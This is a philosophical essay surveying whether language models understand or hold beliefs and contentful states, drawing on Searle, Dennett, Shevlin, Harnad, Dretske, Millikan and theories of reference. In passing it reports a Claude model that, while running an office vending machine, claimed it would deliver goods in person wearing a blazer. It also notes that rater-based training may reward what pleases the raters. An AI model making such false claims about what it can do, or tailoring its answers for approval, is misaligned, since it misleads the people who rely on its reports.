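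Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough. But a little man passing messages inside a robot's head is an unusual causal link, and Fodor objected that its failure does not show that every link would fail. He seems to be right. Searle's version of the robot shows that the man learns nothing about hamburgers from the camera, but supporters of the systems reply had already questioned whether the man's knowledge matters. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links were right, a difficulty now known as the symbol grounding problem.

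The brain-simulator reply is a direct objection to premise 3. Suppose a program copies every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the copy does not understand Chinese, it is hard to see how the speaker does. Searle replied by replacing the computer with a man who operates a system of water pipes. The man turns valves according to a rule book, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle found it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand. He concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce intentional states.

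This example relies less on the man's ignorance than the original did, because he now only operates the machinery. It relies mostly on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything. That feeling is harder to trust in a gradual version of the simulation, in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. Zenon Pylyshyn observed in 1980 that, on Searle's view, she would go on speaking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. She could never report the change. Searle's defenders can reply that some real changes, such as going bald, have no sharp beginning, but they still need to say what she has lost.

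Searle accepted that people would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to a robot that had a simulated brain and behaved like a person. He thought they would stop once they learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. However, someone who had been married to the robot for thirty years might still attribute intentionality to it after learning this.

The other-minds reply is an objection to Searle's denial that the room understands Chinese. People judge whether others understand Chinese by what they say and do, so consistency seems to require the same standard for a computer. Searle answered that the dispute is about what we attribute to other people, not how we know they have it. This distinction is fair, just as a fever is different from the evidence for it. But it creates a problem for Searle, because if two creatures could behave identically while only one understood,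 natural selection could not have favoured the one that did. He would need another explanation of why people have real understanding and not just the appearance of it.

### From written rules to learned weights

Schank's group wrote its restaurant scripts by hand, whereas a large language model's weights come from training and mean little to anyone who reads them. The man in Searle's room could still run such a model by hand. He would look up a list of numbers for each Chinese token, multiply and add as the network's layers require, and use the resulting probabilities to pick the next token. He would still understand no Chinese. Searle intended his argument to cover "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", and arithmetic on weights is as formal as a script.

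But the example is harder to imagine with a large network. One with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, so at one per second the man would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland warned in 1990 against trusting intuitions about such cases. They described someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Understanding might likewise be hard to recognise in such a slow process. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who has written on computation and consciousness, replies that slowness alone does not prevent a system from thinking. If so, the man's pace gives us reason to distrust our reaction to the room, but we can't conclude from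 it whether the room understands.

The Churchlands also thought that neural networks escape Searle's criticism. They agreed that the room understands nothing, but blamed the kind of computation it performs. They held that the brain transforms vectors rather than applying rules to sentence-like symbols. Andy Clark similarly accepted Searle's verdict on Schank's programs but rejected it for networks, because he thought their finer-grained structure could matter. Language models transform vectors too, but an ordinary computer does this in formal steps, so anyone who credits these models with understanding on these grounds must still deny premise 3.

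Learned weights more clearly affect another of Searle's claims, that whatever intentionality computers seem to have exists only in the minds of their programmers and users. This was plausible for Schank's programs, because a programmer had decided which symbol would stand for a restaurant, but no engineer makes that decision for a language model. In a conversation with Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright compares training to evolution because it keeps the changes in connection strength that improve the model's guesses. He says that nobody tells the model what words mean, but that researchers find a representation of their meanings in its mathematics.

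Searle could answer that the researchers are now doing the interpreting. But an intervention can show that they are wrong about what a pattern does, which suggests that the network has some organisation of its own. This does not yet show that the organisation has content, because they could also be wrong about what a valve does in a car engine, even though the valve isn't about anything.

### Trained to predict tokens

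Many people dismiss language models on simpler grounds than Searle's. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives several examples, including the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's description of an LLM as "just a statistical algorithm". Such critics reason that engineers train these models to predict the next token, so that is all the models do.

This is the redescription fallacy mentioned earlier. Millière and Buckner point out that it overlooks post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped the heart by favouring animals that left more offspring, but a description of the heart that mentioned only offspring would leave out that it pumps blood. Similarly, a network trained only to predict text may learn to translate, because translating helps it predict text in which a sentence appears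 in two languages.

Shevlin criticises a related argument about how a model works now, which is that beliefs may seem to have nothing left to explain if matrix multiplication explains everything an LLM does. He replies with the cognitive scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of description. For example, we can describe a person's sense of temperature by its purpose, which is to detect when the surroundings are too hot or cold. We can also describe how the nervous system compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or how particular neurons carry those signals. All three descriptions can be true at once. If a complete low-level description ruled out beliefs, it would rule them out in people too.

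Exposing the fallacy removes a bad argument against understanding in LLMs, but it does not provide a good argument for it, and better objections remain. Some proofs in complexity theory establish limits on what transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, can compute under certain constraints. Some critics also argue that LLMs mostly interpolate between familiar examples, and they point to models that fail when someone rewords a task. This objection does not depend on the fallacy because it rests on evidence about what trained models do. Searle's argument is also unaffected, since he would say the same about a program trained for any other purpose.

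Facts about training can still weaken some evidence, such as an LLM's testimony about its own mind. Shevlin notes that people constantly mention their thoughts and feelings in the texts LLMs learn from. We should therefore expect an LLM to mention thoughts and feelings whether or not it has any. This does not show that the LLM has none, but it makes the LLM's testimony a poor reason to think it does.

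### McCarthy's thermostat

Most of Searle's critics accept premise 2, that human minds have contents, and ask whether machines could have them too. Philosophers in another tradition start from much simpler machines and question whether human contents are as special as Searle supposes.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is "sometimes correct if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. He was willing to start by ascribing beliefs to thermostats. When Searle asked what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy replied that it believed the room was too hot, too cold or just right (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024).

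McCarthy considered mental qualities one at a time and asked when it is useful to ascribe each of them. On this approach, a thermostat could believe that the room is cold without having any beliefs about its own beliefs. His claim is therefore more modest than it sounds, because he did not assume that a machine with one mental quality must have the rest.

Searle replied that the study of the mind begins with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and he considered any theory that implies otherwise false. Beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and he could find none of these qualities in a "hunk of metal on the wall". He admitted that he was asserting this starting point without argument, but he did argue that a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which it can't do if it attributes beliefs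 to all of them.

The complaint has some force, but McCarthy can explain part of the difference by pointing to the qualities that thermostats lack. It is less clear what he gains by using the word "belief" for the thermostat, since an owner who knows that it turns the heating on below 19 degrees can already predict what it will do.

### The intentional stance and the two-bitser

Dennett developed a more systematic account of when it is useful to ascribe beliefs. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

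Someone playing chess against a computer could hardly predict its moves from the voltages in its circuits. But she will often predict them correctly if she assumes that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably works on it. He denied that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction, because the strategy works only where there are real patterns in behaviour. A description of every voltage that left out the threat to the queen would miss one of these patterns.

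Searle would say that the program's beliefs are borrowed from the people who built it, whereas human beliefs are not. Dennett rejected this contrast, using the example of the soft-drink machine described earlier, which he called a "two-bitser". Whether the machine's internal state counts as detecting a quarter or a Panamanian quarter-balboa depends on which coin its owners want. In his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", he argued that human mental states depend on purposes outside them in much the same way.

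Dennett imagined someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her hibernating body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that she could never have foreseen. Many people would say that it has only derived intentionality, since it exists to serve her interests. But evolutionary biologists describe human bodies as survival machines for genes. Dennett concluded that if being built to preserve something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, then human intentionality is also derived, from natural selection.

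Dennett also concluded that if content depends on what selection built a state to do, there may be no further fact about whether the frog's cell means "fly" or "small dark moving thing" when both descriptions fit its history equally well. He thought the same was true of human thoughts. On this view, people's thoughts have content, but not the perfectly definite and self-sufficient kind that Searle had in mind.

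The comparison with the drinks machine is weak in one respect, because the machine's owners have purposes and natural selection has none. If original intentionality is aboutness that other intentional phenomena do not explain, then contents that came from natural selection would count as original. Dennett would then have explained where original intentionality comes from without showing that nobody has it. His argument is still a problem for Searle, because if a process with no purposes can give contents to a brain, Searle needs a reason to think that a similar process could not give them to a machine. Searle would answer that contents come from the brain's causal powers, whatever process produced the brain, but he never identified those powers.

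### Beliefs for language models

Cappelen and Dever (2025) infer that a language model has beliefs from its ability to answer questions, without first defending a theory of belief. The argument is attractive because people judge one another in this way. People don't consult a theory of content before deciding that a pharmacist who answers a question believes what she says.

The argument that language models have beliefs because they answer questions relies too heavily on the word "answer". A machine at a railway station can answer a question about when the next train leaves, but few people would say that it believes anything. If this counts as answering, answering does not require beliefs. If it does not count, sceptics will deny that language models answer questions either. A language model can handle follow-up questions on almost any subject, while the railway machine only reads out a timetable.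 That difference is relevant, but it makes the case for beliefs depend more on flexibility than on our calling both outputs answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start instead from existing theories of the mind. They say that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They take conditions for representation from several theories, such as that internal states carry information about the world and help cause the system's behaviour, and argue that LLMs meet each one. They are less confident that LLMs have the required dispositions to act. To have goals, a model would need to behave consistently enough for those goals to be the best explanation of what it writes. They find LLMs' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

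Their case for representation relies mainly on theories that explain it through physical processes. They mostly set aside theories that make it depend on conscious experience, because it is hard to say whether an AI system has any. Someone who accepts Searle's later view that intentionality requires consciousness can therefore grant most of their evidence and still reject the conclusion.

Shevlin compares three attitudes to AI minds. One is that LLMs are mindless and people should not describe them in mental terms. Another, which he adapts from a 2023 proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, is to treat their apparent beliefs and feelings as roleplay. We can then predict a chatbot's behaviour as we would that of a character in a novel, without thinking that it has a mind. This approach works well for some of chatbots' odder outputs. For example, when the AI company Anthropic put a version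 of its Claude model in charge of an office vending machine, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Roleplay usually involves an actor, however. An actor playing an angry man shouts because he really intends to seem angry. If there is no actor behind a chatbot's role, something else has to explain why the chatbot keeps to the role while taking in new information and carrying out tasks. One possible explanation is that it copies patterns in human writing, though Shevlin thinks this suits older, erratic models better than current assistants, which behave more consistently.

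Shevlin therefore favours treating LLMs as minimal cognitive agents, which may have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He calls some mental concepts "deep" because they depend on particular mechanisms. Nausea is one, and an LLM is unlikely to have it. Belief is "shallower", since we usually ascribe it based on stable patterns of behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against farming animals, we say she believes eating meat is wrong, without asking how her brain stores the belief. Shevlin deliberately leaves aside whether LLMs have intentionality in any demanding sense, so one could accept his proposal and still think their beliefs have only borrowed content.

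### Does attribution come too cheaply?

If a system has beliefs whenever attributing them to it helps us predict its behavior, then a chess program has beliefs, and so does Block's lookup table. Dennett was prepared to accept much of this. He described his view as the broadest liberalism and was happy to give up "a few recalcitrant intuitions" for its generality. He could still exclude most thermostats in practice, because we rarely learn more by treating them as agents than by looking at their design.

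Shevlin has two replies that concede less. The first is that a chess program's beliefs concern only the game, whereas an LLM's belief-like states cover nearly every subject people write about. An LLM can also combine these states to reach new conclusions, and in some systems they guide action. A category that included people and LLMs might therefore help explain how both behave, while one that also included chess programs would be too broad to explain much.

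His second reply is that belief may vary along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence and how widely it affects other reasoning. Human beliefs differ in these ways. People with Capgras delusion, for example, are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet they often fail to work out the implications, such as who arranged the replacement or why. A thermostat's states would rank close to zero on every dimension. An LLM's states might be very belief-like in their range but much less so in their permanence, since it loses much of what it picks up in one conversation when the next begins.

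A scale of this kind makes it harder for a system to count as a believer, but it measures the features that led us to talk of belief in the first place. Searle would say that a system could score highly on all of them and understand nothing. Realists such as Fodor deny that behaviour settles the matter because they hold that beliefs are internal states with a particular structure. On their view, treating a system as a believer might make it easy to predict even if it had no beliefs. Some realist accounts are very demanding. According to one, a person's beliefs tend to grow stronger when left alone, and evidence against them causes discomfort, so an LLM is unlikely to have beliefs in that sense.

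Shevlin replies that such accounts may describe human belief without describing belief in general. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of cell. A theory of vertebrate vision should mention the vertebrate type, but if we required it for all vision, we would have to conclude that bees are blind. Discomfort at contrary evidence looks like a peculiarity of one kind of believer, but it is harder to say this about having content of one's own. If a state is not really about anything, there seems to be nothing that is believed.

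## How an internal state or a word could come to be about something

Fodor thought that the right causal links to the world could give a robot's symbols content, but he admitted that nobody knew which links were right. Some philosophers have since tried to explain content by the history of the internal state, others by the history of the word or by how a system's states relate to one another. The choice matters for language models because many of them are connected to tides, horses and cities only through text.

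### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead her only to more strings of characters, and she could look them up for years without learning that one of them stands for horses. Harnad called the question of how a system's symbols could have a meaning that was not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" the symbol grounding problem, in a passage quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

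The symbol grounding problem grew out of Searle's Chinese room, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad asked a narrower question. He wanted to know what would make a symbol meaningful, whether or not the system containing it understood anything, and he thought the problem had a solution. He proposed tying some symbols to the senses. A system would store copies of the shapes that horses project onto its camera and extract the features that separate horses from other things. It could then learn other symbols from definitions, so a system with grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes" could learn "zebra" from a dictionary. Harnad also co-wrote *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which examines how many words a reader must already know before she can learn the rest from definitions.

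Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a link between the symbol "horse" and a stored image of a horse only joins one internal state to another, which leaves unexplained why the image is about horses. They make the same objection to other things that researchers call grounding, such as links between words, shared assumptions in a conversation, and links to a database. They argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing itself, avoids this objection. They call their version the vector grounding problem because language models compute with vectors, not written symbols. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

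Bender and Koller's 2020 argument concerns systems that learn from text. They imagine two English speakers who live on neighbouring islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate. Their premise is that nobody can learn this relation from form alone, which here means the signals and their order.

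They expected the octopus to give itself away eventually, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the islanders may never notice the change. Without anything to test, the story rests on the intuition behind the Chinese room, that the replies are right but the octopus means nothing by them. Not everyone shares that intuition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which researchers in natural language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could gain any real understanding of language.

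### How a state acquires a function

Information alone could not explain why a bee is a mistake for the frog's fly-detecting cell. Function-based theories add what the cell is supposed to do. Dretske worked out a version based on learning in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Its steps are easiest to follow in an example, such as a young jay that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits:

1. Before the meal, a state in the jay's visual system, C, occurs whenever a monarch is in front of it. C indicates monarchs in the way that smoke indicates fire, but it has no job to do.
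2. After the jay vomits, its brain changes so that C makes it turn away.
3. The change affects C, and not some state that goes with clear skies or ripe berries, because C is the one that indicates monarchs. Learning has recruited C for what it indicates.
4. C thereby acquires the function of indicating monarchs.
5. Later, a harmless butterfly with the same markings sets C off. C has failed to do what learning recruited it for, so the jay has misrepresented the butterfly as a monarch.

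This account also gives meaning a way to affect behaviour, which Dretske thought computers lacked. The jay turned away at that moment because C occurred, but C has that effect because it indicates monarchs. For the same reason, Dretske required each animal to do its own learning. Some moths dive by instinct when they hear a bat. They have this wiring because of what happened to their ancestors, so what a moth's own state indicates does not explain its dive.

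Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that natural selection is enough to make a state about something. She also focused more on how an animal uses a state than on what causes it. On her theory, a state's content is the condition that had to hold for the state to help the animal's ancestors in the way that explains why the animal still has it. The frog's cell makes the tongue shoot out, which fed ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the firing means food. A state can therefore mean something that it rarely indicates. When beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because the few correct ones explain why beavers still do it.

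Fodor wanted a theory of meaning that didn't rely on functions or history. Suppose a farmer sometimes mistakes a horse for a cow on a dark night. If cows stopped making her think "cow", horses would stop too, but better lighting would stop only the horses from doing so. Fodor concluded that her thought means cow because the mistaken cases depend on the correct ones and not the other way round. He called this asymmetric dependence. Critics reply that the theory does not explain why the dependence runs in this direction. The natural explanation is that her thought already means cow, but that would make Fodor's argument circular. His theory also implies that the frog makes few errors. Flies and bees set off its cell because they look alike, so neither effect depends on the other, and the cell apparently means any small dark moving thing.

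### Swampman and the jay's mistake

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it could not recognise his friends because it had never met them.

Dretske's and Millikan's theories have the more drastic consequence that Swampman has no thought about being wet when he shouts that he is wet, because neither learning nor selection has given any of his states a function. Fodor's theory depends only on what would cause those states now, so on that theory he can have thoughts immediately. Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan accepted this result but denied that it matters. Her theory is meant to explain what thoughts are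 in actual animals, just as chemistry explains what gold is, so a freak that resembles the real thing is not a counterexample. This reply would be more persuasive if thoughts were as clearly a natural kind as gold is. Dretske could add that Swampman would soon begin to have thoughts, because he would start learning.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies the case to an accidental duplicate of a language model, which nobody trained on human writing. It argues that the duplicate's sentences would not be true, even though they would match the original's word for word. An ordinary copy is different because its weights result from the original's training. On a function-based theory, no one could tell from a network's weights whether its states were about anything without also knowing how it got those weights.

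A state's function may also be too indefinite to settle what the state represents, as Dennett thought in the frog's case. The poisonous butterfly the jay ate was a monarch, but it was also a thing with orange and black wings. If learning recruited C because it indicated such wings, C is correct about the harmless butterfly too, and the jay has made no mistake. Theorists disagree in the same way about the frog. Millikan holds that the frog's state represents food, while Karen Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving.

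Dretske suggested in 1986 that richer learning would narrow the choice. Suppose the jay could also recognise monarchs by their smell and flight, and stopped relying on wing markings wherever they misled it. Monarchs would then be the only thing these cues had in common, and the best explanation of why learning kept the state. This makes content a matter of degree in simple creatures, which seems reasonable. It also suggests that a model whose state responds to a city under many descriptions, and in several languages, is a better candidate for having thoughts about the city than a model whose state responds only to the city's name.

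### Does training give a model states about the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue that a model's states can be about the world if they carry information about it and if a history of selection or learning has given them the function of carrying that information. Training text helps meet the first condition. People wrote that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is, so a state that depends on what they wrote depends indirectly on Canberra.

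The function is harder to establish. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting the next token is not the right kind of task to give internal states functions that concern the world. Suppose someone has mistakenly written online that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Pre-training penalises the network for predicting anything other than what the writer put next, so "Sydney" is the best prediction there. Such training seems to give states the function of tracking what people write, and the facts matter only when they affect the writing.

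However, the objection may also rule out accepted cases of representation. Natural selection kept the frog's cell because catching flies helped frogs leave more descendants, yet nobody concludes that the cell represents descendants. Likewise, if tracking Canberra helps a network predict text, some of its states may have the function of tracking Canberra. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves allow for grounding in limited domains without human feedback.

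Their main case rests on post-training. When people rate a model's answers partly for accuracy, "Sydney" gets a low rating even if many writers believed it. Post-training then strengthens states that contribute to correct answers about Australia, so tracking the facts is part of their function. If one of these states later leads the model to answer "Sydney", that state has failed at its function, as C did when it responded to the harmless butterfly.

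Raters can judge accuracy only by what they believe, and they may also reward what pleases them, so one could argue that post-training gives the states the function of tracking approval. The same problem arose with the jay, and it arises with people too. A child learns the word "bird" from adults who sometimes mistake a bat for one, but her concept is still about birds, rather than whatever adults would call a bird, because most of the adults' corrections are right. Post-training can plausibly work the same way on subjects that raters know well or can check, but this is less likely where they are guessing.

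The soft-drink machine's content changes when its owners start using it for a different coin, whereas new owners who used the model for another purpose would not change what its training recruited its states to do. This difference is a reply to the objection that the raters' purposes make the model's content borrowed, like the machine's. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such states are about things, which they say is unlikely to be enough for understanding.

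Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that a camera or a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's words to be about things. They illustrate this with an imaginary implant, the "sensorigraph", which records everything its wearer sees, hears and does. Engineers fit millions of people with one at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, as Harnad wanted. But it would be predicting recordings just as a language model predicts text, without dealing with an actual football. They accept that the recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does, but consider this a difference of degree.

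The example shows that sensory data are not enough, but not that bodies are unimportant. If a robot closes its gripper too early and drops a cup, it gets feedback that doesn't depend on what anyone believes about cups. A robot that learns from such failures meets Dretske's conditions more clearly than a chatbot does. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models are now more often part of systems that use tools. A model that learns from whether a program it wrote runs correctly gets some of the same kind of correction.

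### Words that bring their reference with them

A word can refer to something even if the speaker's internal states have very little connection with that thing. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words. In the other, a student called Luke, who has read one inaccurate line about Peano, texts them. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's statement is about Peano even though he could not tell the two men apart and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

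Mandelkern and Linzen use the externalist theories that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s to explain Luke's success. Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because she relies on others who know the difference.

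If this is right, Bender and Koller's premise does not show that a model's words fail to refer. It is about what a system can learn from form, but the forms in training text have histories of use, and speakers need not know those histories for their words to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that a model's words refer. They think that depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, which may require some minimal intention to use words as others do. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that his words refer. But Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out, which may be why readers count him as a speaker.

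Kripke held that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if she intends to use the name as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so she has not borrowed its reference. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that a model's design can replace this intention, because engineers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp dropped the requirement in the same year, arguing that children and people who speak involuntarily can pass on a reference just by repeating a word.

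*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues against Koch that training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. It compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy, which doesn't amount to joining a conversation with Kant. But a count ignores almost everything about how Kant used the word, whereas a model's use of "Peano" depends in detail on how people have used the name. The article also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is weak evidence. The article instead traces the truth of a model's sentences to the model's designers, who intend it to give true answers. Similarly, a thermostat's display can state the temperature correctly because someone designed it to do so.

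Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses. Language models often write sentences that nobody has written before, which seems to count against this view. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a much simpler program that chooses each word according to which short sequences are common in its data. Even this program's new sentences can derive their meaning from the people who wrote the data.

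New names are harder to explain. Suppose a model draws a boat out of keyboard characters, calls one of the sails "Marlo" and later offers to make Marlo larger. Nobody in the training data used "Marlo" for that sail, so the model can't have inherited the reference from that text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism has to become very complicated to explain such cases, and that it predicts a model's behaviour less well than the hypothesis that the model has beliefs and intentions. Interpretationists should therefore count new names as evidence that the model has them. Others could say that "Marlo" refers to the sail only because the user interprets it that way. Pepp suggests a middle position, that the model has a basic ability to have an object in mind, which might not require full beliefs or intentions.

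Even if a model's words inherit their reference, that shows little about whether the model's own states are about anything. A photocopied tide table refers to tides, but the photocopier has no thoughts about them. Emma Borg, who also defends inherited meaning, denies that the models have original intentionality.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words have even inherited meaning. They argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable communicative intentions, and that language models have none.

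Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first claim with ambiguous sentences. Sita thinks she sees a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to fix what "bat" means, even when another interpretation is more natural. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to connect a speaker to one of them. The intentions need not be explicit, since children speak meaningfully without knowing what a linguistic convention is.

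Their case against language models is weaker. They argue that a model gives "bat" the same vector whichever meaning the writer had in mind, but this is true only until attention adjusts the vector to fit the context. They commit the redescription fallacy again when they argue that any intentions a model had would concern tokens because it learns to predict tokens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, whose words mean something wildly different from ours. If English* text had the same statistics as English text, a network trained on either would end up with the same weights. They conclude that models are sensitive to patterns in text and not, as Lederman and Mahowald had claimed, to whether it is intelligible. But writers affect a model's training only through the text they produce, so holding the text fixed removes the only way their meanings could make a difference.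 One could similarly show that a thermometer is insensitive to heat by holding its mercury still. Externalists can also accept that identical networks might refer to different things, because they already think this can happen with people.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots are useful because readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the replies. They call the meaning that readers supply "ersatz meaning". If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions bats, she takes it to mean the animals because otherwise it would be irrelevant. This describes the reader well, but it doesn't explain why the model's next ten answers will also fit the animals. Presumably some internal state distinguishes the two meanings of "bat" and guides the output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so whether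 the model has one depends on whether that state represents anything. Their second claim therefore requires an answer to the grounding problem.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, although no such machine exists. On their view, its meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, that is, its relations to concepts such as energy, friction and impossibility. People reveal such relations when they write, so a network could learn them from text. To find out whether a network has learned them, we would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

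Some relations between words match relations between things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use to display them. The model supplied codes for other colours with good accuracy, so it had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another. But the codes are also symbols, and the result does not explain what makes any of them about colours.

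The main difficulty for conceptual-role theories is explaining what connects a network of concepts to the actual world. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks could be coherent, so something besides coherence has to connect one of them to the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about "and". A statement of the form "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. An electrical circuit whose lamp lights only when both switches are on follows the same pattern, but the pattern alone does not make the circuit about truth.

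Another difficulty is holism. If a word's meaning depends on all its relations, learning one new fact about the moon changes what "tide" means, and two people hardly ever mean the same thing by it. Defenders can reply that communication requires only similar roles, but then they need a way to measure similarity. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block's original version of the theory included links to perception and action, which text-only models lack. Block also wondered whether a conceptual role is a kind of content or merely helps determine it.

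Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, objects that relations between internal states are not enough because meaning depends on social norms. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that a person who asserts something takes on a commitment, which others can challenge and hold her to. On this view, a language model takes on no commitments, so its users alone decide what its sentences count as, and greater capability would not change this. The argument is good about responsibility but less convincing about content, because a dog can wrongly expect food in its bowl without making a commitment to anyone.

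Relations and history may explain more together than either does alone. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that people's practice of referring to things has left traces in the relations between words, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. The relations would then explain how the model's states work, and their human source would help explain why those states are about this world rather than another with the same structure.

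In the table below, the text-only model has only been pre-trained, the post-trained model has also learned from ratings of its answers, and the robot learns from the results of its own actions.

| Account | What it requires | Text-only model | Post-trained model | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad's sensory grounding | Links from some symbols to sensory categories | No | No, without sensory input | Yes |
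| Dretske's learned functions | A state that learning recruited for what it indicates | Doubtful, since the functions may concern only text | Possibly, if ratings follow the facts | Yes |
| Millikan's selected functions | A state that survived because using it helped when some condition held | Doubtful, for the same reason | Possibly, if accuracy explains why the state survived | Yes, if the state survived because it helped the robot act |
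| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Mistaken uses that depend one-way on correct ones | Unclear, since things affect it only through text | Unclear | Possibly |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information about the world, and the function of carrying it | In limited domains at most | Yes, for some models | Yes, but because of how it learns and not because it has a body |
| Inherited reference | Words with the right history of use | Possibly, for its words | Possibly, for its words | Possibly, but its body is not needed |
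| Communicative intentions | An intention, perhaps implicit, to convey something | No, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Depends on whether it has such intentions |
| Conceptual role | States that relate to one another as concepts do | Partly | Partly | Partly, with the links to perception and action that Block required |

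## Learning from experience: memorised answers, shortcuts and general procedures

On Dretske's account, learning can give content to an internal state. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and later Robert Brandom, set a higher standard for having a concept. They held that an animal could learn to pick out red things without ever making a mistake and still lack the concept of red.

### The trained parrot

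According to Wanderer's *Parrots*, Brandom often introduces his views by asking how a parrot that reliably says "That's red" in front of red things differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Both have what he calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning they dependably respond one way to red things and another way to everything else. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom accepts that nobody could learn about the world by observation without such dispositions, but points out that they are common. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and thermostats and land mines also respond selectively.

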